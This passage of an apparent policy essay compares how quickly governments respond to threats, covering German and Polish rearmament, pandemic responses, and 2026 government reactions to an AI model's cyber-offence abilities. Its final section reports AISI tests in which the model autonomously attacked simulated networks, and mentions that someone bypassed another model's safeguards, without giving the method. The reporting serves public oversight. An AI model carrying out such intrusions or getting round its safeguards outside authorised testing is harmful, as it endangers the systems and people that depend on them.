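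Contracting sped up in 2023, when the Bundestag approved 55 large purchases worth €47 billion. By March 2024 contracts covered almost two-thirds of the fund, according to *Pressemitteilung zum Jahresbericht 2023 (65. Bericht)* (Wehrbeauftragte des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024), a press release from Högl's office. Payments lagged by a year or two. *Bewirtschaftung des Sondervermögens „Bundeswehr“* (Bundesregierung, 2025), a reply to questions from the CDU/CSU, puts them at €5.8 billion in 2023 and €17.2 billion in 2024. By the end of January 2025, almost three years after the speech, the government had committed about €82 billion and paid €23.6 billion.

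Some of the fund's spending only replaced money from the normal budget. The CDU/CSU pointed out that the normal budget for military purchases had fallen from €9.8 billion in 2022 to €2.7 billion in 2024, so about €7 billion of the fund's €17.2 billion made up for the cut. The government answered that the fund and the normal budget had to be considered together. That is reasonable as accounting, but Scholz had presented the fund as extra money. Shifting purchases into the fund left more room for wages, fuel and repairs in the normal budget, which the debt brake still limited. It also left a gap of almost €30 billion in the plans for 2028, when the fund would be empty.

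### The end of the coalition and the reform of March 2025

The coalition broke up over the debt brake. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court struck down the government's transfer of €60 billion of unused pandemic credit to a climate fund. The ruling removed money that the three parties had been using to avoid choosing between their priorities. A year later they could not agree on a budget for 2025. Scholz wanted to declare an emergency because of the war and borrow more, partly for Ukraine. Lindner refused, and Scholz dismissed him on 6 November 2024. The FDP left the government, and Germany held an early election on 23 February 2025.

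Friedrich Merz, the leader of the CDU, won the February 2025 election after campaigning against new debt. By 4 March he had agreed with the SPD to exempt most defence spending from the debt brake and to borrow €500 billion for infrastructure. This required a constitutional amendment, which they put to the outgoing Bundestag before the new one met on 25 March. They did so because the amendment needed a two-thirds majority, and the CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens would have only 413 of the 630 seats in the new Bundestag, seven too few. They would then have needed votes from the Left Party, which opposed rearmament, or from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD).

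The old Bundestag first debated the bill on 13 March (Bundestag, 2025). The Greens now had a veto and used it to change the bill (Noerr, *German Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending*, 2025). Besides defence, the final text also exempts civil protection, the intelligence services and IT security from the debt brake (Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 109, 115 und 143h)*, 2025). The exemption covers the part of this combined spending that exceeds 1 percent of GDP. Three years earlier, the Greens had failed to get cyber security and civil protection into the special fund.

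The Bundestag passed the reform on 18 March by 513 votes to 207 (NBC New York, 2025). The Bundesrat approved it on 21 March, 26 days after the election and 17 days after the two parties announced their plan. The FDP had instead proposed a new special fund of up to €300 billion, according to *Lockerung der Schuldenbremse*, a page on the voting-record site abgeordnetenwatch.

Acting so quickly was politically damaging. Alice Weidel, a leader of the AfD, called the package the worst deception of voters in the history of the Federal Republic (Eunews, 2025). She had an obvious interest in saying so, but Merz had reversed his position within days and relied on a parliament that voters had just replaced.

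Even with more borrowing, the Bundestag did not pass the 2025 budget until September of that year. For almost nine months, the government worked under provisional rules that make it hard to start new projects. American officials faced a similar wait in 1950 because of the budget calendar.

### Money, equipment and recruits in 2026

The normal defence budget rose quickly once the debt brake no longer limited it.

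| Year | Normal defence budget (€ billion) | Special fund (€ billion) | Total (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50.4 | 0 | 50.4 |
| 2023 | 50.1 | 5.8 | 55.9 |
| 2024 | 52.0 | 17.2 | 69.2 |
| 2025 | 62.3 | about 25 | about 87 |
| 2026 | 82.7 | 25.5 | 108.2 |
| 2027 | 109.7 | 29.6 | 139.3 |

(The special fund's figures are actual payments up to 2024 and plans after that, so they add up to slightly more than €100 billion.)

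Without the new exemption, the government could not have borrowed €57.6 billion of what it planned to borrow in 2026, because the rest of its borrowing was exactly at the limit (Bundestag, *Etat 2026 des Bundes mit Ausgaben von 524,54 Milliarden Euro beschlossen*, 2025). The Bundestag passed the 2027 budget on 27 November 2026, and the finance ministry expects yearly interest payments to rise from €41 billion in 2027 to about €81 billion in 2030 (Hansen, *Haushalt 2027*, 2026). The coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD argued for months over that budget too, but the last big dispute was about a tax on electricity (taz, *Höchststand bei Verteidigungsausgaben*, 2026).

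In April 2026 the defence ministry told a member of the Bundestag that it could not centrally count how many of the Bundeswehr's orders had arrived and entered service. The question concerned 47,000 contracts worth €111 billion, signed since Scholz's speech. Hollister (2026) quotes the reply in *„Geld spielt keine Rolle“*, a hostile opinion piece, and accuses the ministry of contradicting itself, because a spokeswoman also said that it knew whether suppliers were fulfilling their contracts. Both statements could be true if each office tracks its own contracts and nobody adds them up. Even so, the government can't easily tell how far its rearmament has progressed.

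Individual projects have had mixed results. The ministry signed a contract for 62 light combat helicopters in December 2023, one day after the budget committee approved it, and the first arrived within a year. But Pressecop24's *Kampfhubschrauber ohne Schuss*, citing Der Spiegel, reported in November 2026 that federal auditors had found the helicopters initially fit only for training. The ammunition for their guns was unsafe, and the army had broken off test firings of their missile in 2025. The article adds that the ministry had planned for some of these limits from the start. The auditors also criticized the Bundeswehr for buying trucks with outdated radios until May 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesrechnungshof rügt Verschwendung von Steuergeldern, unter anderem bei der Bundeswehr* (2026). Converting them will cost more than €100 million.

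In June 2023 the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, announced that Germany would permanently station a brigade in Lithuania. The brigade formally entered service in May 2025, but its main forces will move there only in the second half of 2027, according to the defence ministry (BMVg 2026).

Recruitment improved only recently. Despite large advertising campaigns, the Bundeswehr shrank from 183,000 soldiers in 2022 to about 181,150 at the end of 2024. It then grew to 184,200 by the end of 2025, according to Volksstimme's *Pistorius* (2026), although almost a quarter of recruits were dropping out. Since January 2026, a new law has required 18-year-old men to answer a questionnaire about military service, which remains voluntary. *Bundeswehr übertrifft Personalziel für 2026 bereits im Oktober* (Wacket, 2026) reports 190,600 soldiers at the end of October, slightly above the target range for the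 year. About 97 percent of the men had replied to the questionnaire, and 21 percent of them were interested in serving.

Germany aims to have about 260,000 soldiers by 2035, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundeswehr-Truppenstärke über Plan* (2026). To reach that, the Bundeswehr would have to grow by about 7,500 a year. It grew by 6,400 in the year to October 2026, its largest increase in a long time.

### How long each stage took

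The lengths of Germany's three lags depend on where one starts and stops counting.

| Lag | Short count | Long count |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 3 days, from the invasion to Scholz's speech | almost 8 years, from Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 |
| Decision | 103 days, to the Bundesrat's vote on the special fund | almost 37 months, to the Bundesrat's vote on the debt brake |
| Implementation | more than 5 years, from June 2022 to the brigade's move to Lithuania | more than 10 years, from March 2025 to the troop target for 2035 |

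It seems fairer to measure how long Germany took to recognise the threat from 2014 than from February 2022. Russia took territory from Ukraine by force in 2014, yet the Parliamentary Commissioner writes that defending Germany and its allies remained "merely theoretical" for a long time afterwards.

The June 2022 vote authorized the government to buy a list of equipment but did not settle who would pay for crews, ammunition and repairs after 2027. In March 2025, the Bundestag's budget committee noted that the old debt rule left little room for more spending. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory would care more about the March 2025 date than the June 2022 one.

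### Poland

Poland moved much faster than Germany. Its cabinet approved a Homeland Defence Act two days before the invasion. The lower house passed it almost unanimously on 11 March 2022, and the president signed it a week later. The act required the government to spend at least 3 percent of GDP on defence from 2023 and created a fund at a state-owned bank that could borrow outside the normal budget. Poland's constitution also limits public debt, but the government does not count this fund's debt towards the limit, so it did not need a constitutional amendment or a two-thirds majority.

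On 26 August 2022 Poland ordered 180 tanks and 212 howitzers from South Korea. The first deliveries reached the port of Gdynia on 6 December, 285 days after the invasion. By then Germany's special fund had not paid for anything. Germany ordered 18 new tanks in May 2023 to replace those it had given to Ukraine, and expected them in 2025 and 2026. South Korea could deliver quickly because its factories were already making both weapons for its own army. Poland also accepted the existing designs with few changes, whereas the Bundeswehr often asked for its own version.

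Politics helped as well. One party dominated the Polish government, the bill was ready, and the main opposition party voted for it. Poland was also more frightened, with good reason, since it borders Ukraine, Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad and had sent Ukraine more than 200 of its own tanks.

Poland's haste had drawbacks. It did not conclude a second tank contract until August 2025, and the light combat jets it bought from South Korea reportedly arrived without modern missiles. In 2024 the European Union opened a procedure against Poland over its budget deficit, which had several causes besides defence spending. Even so, the Polish army had new tanks within ten months of the invasion.

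### Rules or judgment

Poland differed from Germany both in its politics and in how close the danger was, so we can't tell from this comparison alone which mattered more. Perhaps Germany was slow because its leaders thought the danger was distant and trusted their allies to deal with it. Poland lies between Germany and Russia, American nuclear weapons protect Germany, and from the spring of 2022 the war in Ukraine tied down most of the Russian army.

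The same coalition could act quickly when voters felt the danger directly. In his speech of 27 February 2022, Scholz also promised two terminals for importing liquefied gas, and the first opened on 17 December, less than ten months later. It was a chartered ship at a new jetty, which was easier to provide than a tank brigade. On 29 September the government announced up to €200 billion to protect households and companies from energy prices. The Bundestag approved the borrowing 22 days later, in less than a quarter of the time the special fund had taken, although the sum was twice as large.

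The March 2025 reform also supports this view. Germany had the same constitution as in 2022, and the parties needed the same two-thirds majority, but their confidence in the United States had fallen. On 28 February President Donald Trump quarrelled publicly with Ukraine's president in the White House, and Merz and the SPD announced their plan four days later.

But the energy money also shows why the debt brake was an obstacle to rearmament. The government borrowed it under the emergency clause, and the Constitutional Court confirmed in 2023 that emergency credit can be used only in the year in which parliament declares the emergency. A government can subsidize gas bills that way, but it can't easily order aircraft that will arrive five years later. For a long program, the government needed a constitutional amendment, which it couldn't pass without the opposition's votes.

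German leaders' judgment probably explains more of the delay than the rules do. The Basic Law did not require the Bundeswehr to spend nine years choosing a helmet, and a more frightened coalition could have cut other spending or reformed the debt brake in 2022. In Schweller's terms, German leaders had a consensus about the threat but not about the response. The rules made that disagreement harder to overcome, because each of three parties could block a budget and the opposition could block a lasting solution. They also left the outcome partly to chance, since the majority for reform had only about three weeks left when Merz and the SPD announced their plan.

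The Bundestag had time to argue about the budget because Ukraine kept fighting and the United States kept troops in Europe. If Germany had needed to meet the threat alone within ten months, the special fund would have contributed nothing.

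## The pandemic of 2020 as a test of democratic speed

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread through Europe, the German parliament approved €156 billion of emergency borrowing within four days of a cabinet decision. In 2022, German parties needed 103 days to agree on €100 billion for the armed forces. Researchers recorded each government's response to the pandemic day by day, which makes it the best-measured case of governments facing an exponentially growing danger. The pandemic reached nearly every country within a few weeks, so there are enough cases to compare democracies with autocracies statistically.

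The pandemic is a limited guide to an AI-driven shift in power. A virus has no strategy, and even a late lockdown slowed its spread, whereas a late response to a rival's lead may fail entirely.

### What one week cost

*Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis et al., 2021) found that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments intervened, with a range of 2.2 to 4.3 days. Most early studies had estimated that infections doubled every five to seven days.

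| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 5 days | 2.6-fold | 18-fold |
| 3 days | 5-fold | 128-fold |

An official who believed the five-day figure would have expected infections to take 33 days to grow 100-fold. At the three-day rate they took 20, so the official had almost two weeks less than he thought. Pellis and colleagues also found that the effect of distancing measures usually did not appear in the case numbers for at least nine days, during which cases could grow eightfold. A government that waited until its hospitals were half full was therefore too late to keep them from overflowing.

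### The first British lockdown

China reported an outbreak of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Britain ordered its first lockdown on 23 March 2020. A public inquiry under Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, examined the weeks in between and published its findings in November 2025.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that most of the delay came from slow recognition of the threat. It called February 2020 "a lost month", according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chaired no meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, that month, and government activity slowed during the school half-term break. The Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* blames limited testing, misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that Britain was well prepared. By 13 March it was clear that cases were several times more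 numerous than officials had estimated. Ministers advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home a week later.

Recognition took 73 days from the Chinese announcement, and the decision to lock down took another ten. Parliament caused almost none of this delay. Ministers imposed the lockdown in England through regulations under a 1984 public health act, and the House of Commons did not debate the regulations until May. Even the cabinet was often sidelined, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

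The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, or 48 percent of the deaths in the first wave. It also thought that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advice of 16 March had come sooner.

The figure comes from a model by Knock and colleagues (2021) at Imperial College London. They fitted it to data on deaths, hospital patients and tests, then ran it again with the lockdown a week earlier. Deaths in the first wave fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400 for the lower figure. The week's delay could therefore have caused about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. The central estimate implies that the delay roughly doubled the deaths, whereas a three-day doubling time would have multiplied them by five. Growth had probably slowed after 16 March, as people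 followed the advice or stayed at home by choice.

Critics say the Inquiry relied too heavily on the Imperial model. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as established fact. The statistician Simon Wood (2021) worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that fatal infections were probably already falling before the lockdown began. If he is right, the lockdown order did less than the model assumes, and an earlier one might have saved fewer people than the model estimates.

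That objection is more about which measure worked than about whether the government was late. If voluntary distancing was enough to turn the epidemic around, advising it a week earlier would also have saved many lives. The estimate stops in July 2020, which is a stronger reason for caution. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry does not claim that fewer people would have died over the whole pandemic. People who escaped infection in the spring could still catch the virus in the autumn.

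### Democracies and autocracies compared

Several studies tested whether democracies imposed restrictions later than autocracies. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examined 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. It recorded when each government first closed schools, closed workplaces, cancelled public events, restricted movement or ran an information campaign across the whole country, 138 adoptions in all. Its model counted days from each country's first confirmed case and estimated the chance that a government would adopt a measure on a given day if it had not already done so, controlling for deaths, hospital beds, population density and other differences.

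Each extra point on a 100-point index of electoral democracy lowered the daily likelihood of adoption by about 6 percent (hazard ratio 0.939). The result was barely statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.881 to 0.999. A gap of nine points, or one standard deviation, implies a likelihood about 43 percent lower. Governments also copied their neighbours. Each earlier adoption in the same region raised the likelihood by 32 percent, so two would roughly cancel a nine-point gap in democracy. About four-fifths of the countries took the same four measures within two weeks in March.

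The sample contains hardly any autocracies, so it mostly compares strong democracies with weaker ones. Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020), in *Rights and Deaths*, compared democracies with autocracies directly by looking at how far the virus had spread when governments closed schools, banned public meetings, ordered lockdowns and shut workplaces. Democracies reacted more slowly, and the most solid democracies were especially slow. Cheibub and colleagues conclude that rights are hard to encroach on where they are entrenched. But many democracies took the same measures as autocracies once the threat of death became severe enough. Democracies also differed greatly from one another, and the researchers could not explain why.

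Other studies don't find that democracies were slower. Schmotz and Tansey's *Regime type and decisive responses to Covid-19* (2023) compared two kinds of democracy and two kinds of autocracy across 186 countries, counting from 30 January 2020, when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. It covered eight restrictions and three forms of economic support. Across 3,696 versions of its model, it found almost no evidence that the type of regime affected how quickly or firmly governments acted. Cronert's *Democracy, State Capacity, and COVID-19 Related School Closures* covered 134 countries, counting from the tenth confirmed case in each, and found that democracies closed schools sooner than autocracies. Countries with more effective administrations took longer, perhaps because they were more confident that they could cope. When Cronert (2020) extended the work to 166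 countries, he attributed the faster response to fair and competitive elections.

These results are too mixed to show that democracies are slower in general. They depend on which countries and measures a study includes, and on the date it counts from. Counting from the first confirmed case is especially doubtful because a government that tests few people, or hides what it finds, reports its first case late and therefore appears to respond quickly.

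The studies also measured how soon governments imposed restrictions, which is a poor guide to how well they responded. A government can close schools too early, or order a lockdown that it cannot enforce. Sebhatu and colleagues warn that copying neighbours may have led some countries to act sooner than they needed to. Chiplunkar and Das (2021) found that democracies with freer media were slower to restrict contact but more aggressive in health policies. McMann and Tisch looked at deaths instead of restrictions and found that democracies had prevented more deaths per head, mainly because officials were less corrupt. Deaths are a better measure of success, though autocracies may have reported them less honestly.

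### Suppressed information in Wuhan

The Chinese government's response to the outbreak shows how an autocracy can be slow to recognize a danger and very quick to act on it. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about patients with an illness that looked like SARS, which had spread from China in 2002 and 2003. On 3 January police made him sign a statement saying he had spread false information.

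The Associated Press reconstructed the next two weeks from internal documents in *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* (2020). Between 5 and 17 January, the national disease control centre registered no new cases from local officials, although hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals. On 14 January, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS. Only on 20 January did the government tell the public that the virus was spreading between people. Three days later it closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million, and by early February it had built a new hospital there in about ten days.

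Some of the delay came from ordinary uncertainty, because doctors had no reliable test at first and the early criteria for counting a case were narrow. Whatever its cause, the delay led to many more infections. *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai et al., 2020) estimated that acting one week earlier would have cut cases in China by 66 percent, and acting three weeks earlier by 95 percent. Acting earlier would also have given other countries more warning.

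Most of the cross-national studies would miss this delay. A count that starts from the first or tenth confirmed case may leave out two weeks in which officials report no cases. Schmotz and Tansey's count begins on 30 January, a week after Wuhan was closed. Stasavage's *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* (2020) describes the trade-off over a much longer period. Autocracies can act decisively because they concentrate power, but their secrecy also lets them suppress information and ignore a problem.

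Democracies could not blame a lack of information for slow responses in February, when the news from Wuhan was public. Taiwan had begun checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, and South Korea approved its first Covid test on 4 February. Both democracies had suffered earlier coronavirus outbreaks, SARS in Taiwan and MERS in South Korea in 2015. Recent experience of a similar danger may explain some of the variation that Cheibub and colleagues could not account for.

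### Emergency money

Once governments asked for money or powers, legislatures were faster than in any of the earlier cases except Britain's emergency act of 1940.

| Measure | Start | Law | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American Covid spending act ($8.3 billion) | Bill introduced 4 March 2020 | 6 March 2020 | 2 |
| German emergency budget (€156 billion) | Cabinet decision 23 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 4 |
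| British Coronavirus Act (mainly new powers) | Bill introduced 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 6 |
| American CARES Act (about $2.2 trillion) | Bill introduced 19 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 8 |
| European Union recovery fund (€750 billion) | Proposal 27 May 2020 | 1 June 2021 | 370 |

The Senate passed the CARES Act 96 to 0. Germany used the emergency clause in its debt brake, so it did not have to amend the constitution. The European fund took a year because all 27 member states had to ratify the borrowing, most of them through their parliaments. An alliance of middle powers that needed unanimous consent to act might be similarly slow.

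The money also reached people quickly where the government already had a way to pay them. The US Internal Revenue Service began depositing payments in bank accounts about two weeks after the CARES Act became law. Testing was harder to speed up. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out test kits in early February, but many were faulty, and regulators did not let more laboratories use their own tests until 29 February. Vaccines took longer still, even though scientists developed them faster than any before. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Britain approved its first Covid-19 vaccine 326 days later.

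### Late starts and won wars

Long before the pandemic, people argued about whether democracies are slow to respond to threats. The best-known complaint came from George Kennan, the American diplomat who had proposed containing the Soviet Union. In *American Diplomacy* (1951), he compared a democracy to a prehistoric monster with an enormous body and a brain the size of a pin. It pays little attention to its surroundings and is "slow to wrath", so someone practically has to knock off its tail before it notices. It then fights so blindly that it destroys both its enemy and much of its own habitat.

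Kennan drew his image mainly from the two world wars and made no systematic comparison. Autocrats can also be slow to notice danger. In June 1941, Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of a German attack.

Political scientists who counted wars reached a more favorable view of democracies. David Lake (1992), in *Powerful Pacifists*, found that democracies had won about four-fifths of their wars against autocracies since 1816. He argued that voters stop their leaders from extracting too much wealth from society. In his view, democracies therefore tend to be richer, their citizens support the war effort more willingly, and they form overwhelming coalitions against expansionist states.

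Dan Reiter and Allan Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, also found that democracies usually win their wars, but gave different reasons. In their data, democracies won 93 percent of the wars they started and 63 percent of those in which they were the target, compared with 60 and 34 percent for dictatorships. Reiter and Stam found little evidence that larger economies or help from other democracies explained the difference. They argued that elected leaders avoid wars they might lose, because voters would punish them for losing, and that democratic soldiers show more initiative. Stasavage notes that in 2020 Reiter and Stam suggested democracies might have a similar advantage against disease.

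Michael Desch objects in *Democracy and Victory* (2002) that many of these wars were so unequal that the democracy would have won under any form of government. Even if democracies do have an advantage, that does not show that they prepare in time.

A state that starts a war can choose the date and prepare first. The record of democracies that were attacked is therefore a better guide to how democracies cope with surprise, and it is 30 points worse than the record of those that started wars. Reiter and Stam also found that the democratic advantage shrinks as a war drags on and public support fades. Kennan described nearly the reverse, with a democracy starting badly and finishing strongly. The typical democratic victory in Reiter and Stam's work is a short war that the democracy chose to fight, which is little evidence of how soon it would notice a danger from someone else.

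A country can also win a war after a slow start. The United States counts as a winner of the Second World War, but distance and its allies gave it years to build the forces it ordered in 1940.

Finally, a list of wars leaves out democracies that fell so far behind that they gave in. Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications to Germany in the Munich agreement of September 1938, and German troops occupied Prague less than six months later. Czechoslovakia did not fight a war, so the list does not include its defeat among the democracies' losses.

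## How governments responded to the AI advances of 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it said could find software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers. No one else was known to have this capability, and Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Governments had to respond within weeks. They had been able to observe the pandemic at home, but most could not examine Mythos and had to judge its importance from what others reported.

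| Date | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview; American officials meet bank chiefs | 0 |
| 13 April | Britain's AI Security Institute publishes its tests | 6 |
| 15 April | British ministers write to business leaders | 8 |
| 4 May | Euro-area finance ministers discuss Mythos | 27 |
| Early June | The EU negotiates access for its cybersecurity agency | about 60 |
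| 12 June | A US directive leads Anthropic to disable two newer models | 66 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores the public one | 85 |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | 175 |
| 30 November | Britain's prime minister warns that AI could outrun human control | 237 |
| 2 December | American agencies issue a warning about encryption | 239 |
| 27–28 November 2027 | G20 summit at which Britain wants an agreement | about 600 |

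### The first weeks after Mythos

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with a group of technology companies and one bank, JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair flaws before attackers found them. According to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*, the model found thousands of serious flaws within days. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and 271 were in the Firefox web browser, whose maker repaired them.

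On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to make sure they knew about the risk and were protecting their systems, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting. White House adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the Treasury meeting on television (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026)). Officials had probably heard about the model before the public did, so the date of the announcement is a poor starting point for measuring their recognition lag.

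Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the science ministry, published tests of the model within six days. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level versions of this task before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

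In these tests, AISI had told the model to attack and had given it access to the simulated network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, and could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial site, but it got stuck in the site's ordinary office network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

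Two days after AISI published, the ministers Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis wrote to British business leaders. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) called the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any AISI had tested before. They repeated existing advice that companies should discuss cyber security at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for the government's free warning service. The following week, the communications regulator, Ofcom, told operators of essential services that AISI had found the model "incrementally more capable" than earlier ones at exploiting flaws. The two parts of government had drawn rather different conclusions from the same tests about how large the advance was.

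People outside government disagreed too. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned of possible risks to the whole financial system, while the security expert Bruce Schneier thought early claims might overstate the immediate threat, according to The Record. Earlier AI hacking tools had prompted similar warnings.

The most useful number in the ministers' letter was probably AISI's estimate that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single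 jump.

Over a two-year program, AISI's November figure implied eightfold growth and its April figure implied 64-fold growth, so AISI had at first underestimated the pace, much as early studies of Covid had. But AISI was measuring the length of tasks a model can complete, and an eightfold increase in task length would not mean eight times as many successful attacks.

### Why Britain moved before the European Union

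AISI existed because Rishi Sunak's government had become worried about AI early. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating faster than even they had expected. He announced the institute that November, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By the time Mythos appeared, AISI's staff had been measuring AI's hacking skills for more than two years, so they had tests ready and older results for comparison.

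*How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) explains how Britain's AISI hired technical experts. It could pay them double the usual civil service salary by counting the cost as research spending, and it could get approval for a whole class of jobs at once. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, so he could hear about AISI's results without their first passing through a ministry.

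The European Union had something Britain lacked, which was a law. The AI Act obliges the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include helping people carry out cyber attacks. It had taken a long time to pass:

- The European Commission proposed the act on 21 April 2021, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them.
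- The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 1,198 days after the proposal.
- The duties on makers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025.
- The Commission's power to fine those companies was due to begin on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal and 117 days after Anthropic announced Mythos.

In April 2026 the EU therefore had rules for a model like Mythos but could not yet punish anyone for breaking them. Farrell, who works on EU policy at a think tank, argues that the act still gave the Commission's AI Office some authority over Anthropic, because it covers models from the earliest stage of training if the company plans to sell them in Europe. But Anthropic was not selling Mythos there. The act also does not require models to be approved before they go on sale, as new medicines must be, and Farrell would like to add such a requirement.

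The AI Office was short of experts too. Its technical specialists were on one-year contracts that could be renewed for up to six years in total. The post of lead scientific adviser, which had opened for applications in late 2024, was still empty in April 2026.

Britain moved first partly because it had an institute, while the EU had a statute. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies. In April, AISI had access to the model itself, which most of those bodies did not. AISI had no legal power to demand that access and depended on Anthropic's goodwill.

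The finance ministers of the euro area met in Brussels on 4 May and discussed what to do without access to Anthropic's tool. Germany's central bank had already called on the EU to demand access, arguing that banks could not test their defences against a tool they did not have. The European Central Bank had held calls with the banks' chief risk officers. Switzerland's regulator warned instead that giving banks broad access at once could overwhelm the teams who would have to deal with the flaws the tool found. The ministers reached no agreement with Anthropic or Washington.

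By then the EU had recognized the problem, but the White House had for weeks been blocking Anthropic's proposal to extend access to about 70 more organizations. American officials feared misuse and thought the arrangements for supervising more users were not ready. While they refused, a faster decision in Brussels would have made little difference. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic spying and protects military networks, was using the model itself.

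According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the EU negotiated access to Mythos 5, a newer version, for its cybersecurity agency ENISA in early June, about two months after the announcement.

### The suspension of June 2026

A few days later, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a less powerful relative of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards against misuse. On 12 June, the American government sent Anthropic a directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department had used its export control powers, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

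The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method was narrow, that it had revealed only minor, known flaws, and that other companies' models could find the same ones. The company said it was complying but disagreed, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

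Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but within a week more than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government partly lifted them on 30 June, when Mythos 5 became available again to approved American government bodies and Glasswing participants. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, after 19 days, with extra safeguards.

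The directive was the fastest forceful act by any government in 2026. The Commerce Department needed no new law, and the companies it regulates can switch off a model in minutes, so the implementation lag had almost vanished compared with 1940. But the directive also shows what can go wrong at that speed. It may have been meant to keep foreigners from misusing Fable 5, but it also took the model away from Americans who were using it to repair their software. Anthropic's complaint about procedure seems fair even if one doubts its account of the flaw. The company had publicly supported letting the government block unsafe models through a process with clear rules and technical evidence, but the letter it received gave no details.

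The suspension showed allies the risk of depending on AI models they did not control. ENISA had won access in early June and had at most about two weeks to use it before the suspension. A European bank or hospital that had built its defences around Fable 5 would have lost them on a Friday night without warning, because of a decision its own government had no part in. The German Marshall Fund's paper describes European and other allied reactions as mixed. Security officials on both sides of the Atlantic still trusted each other after years of joint work, but allies began to discuss what they would do if they could not count on access to the best models.

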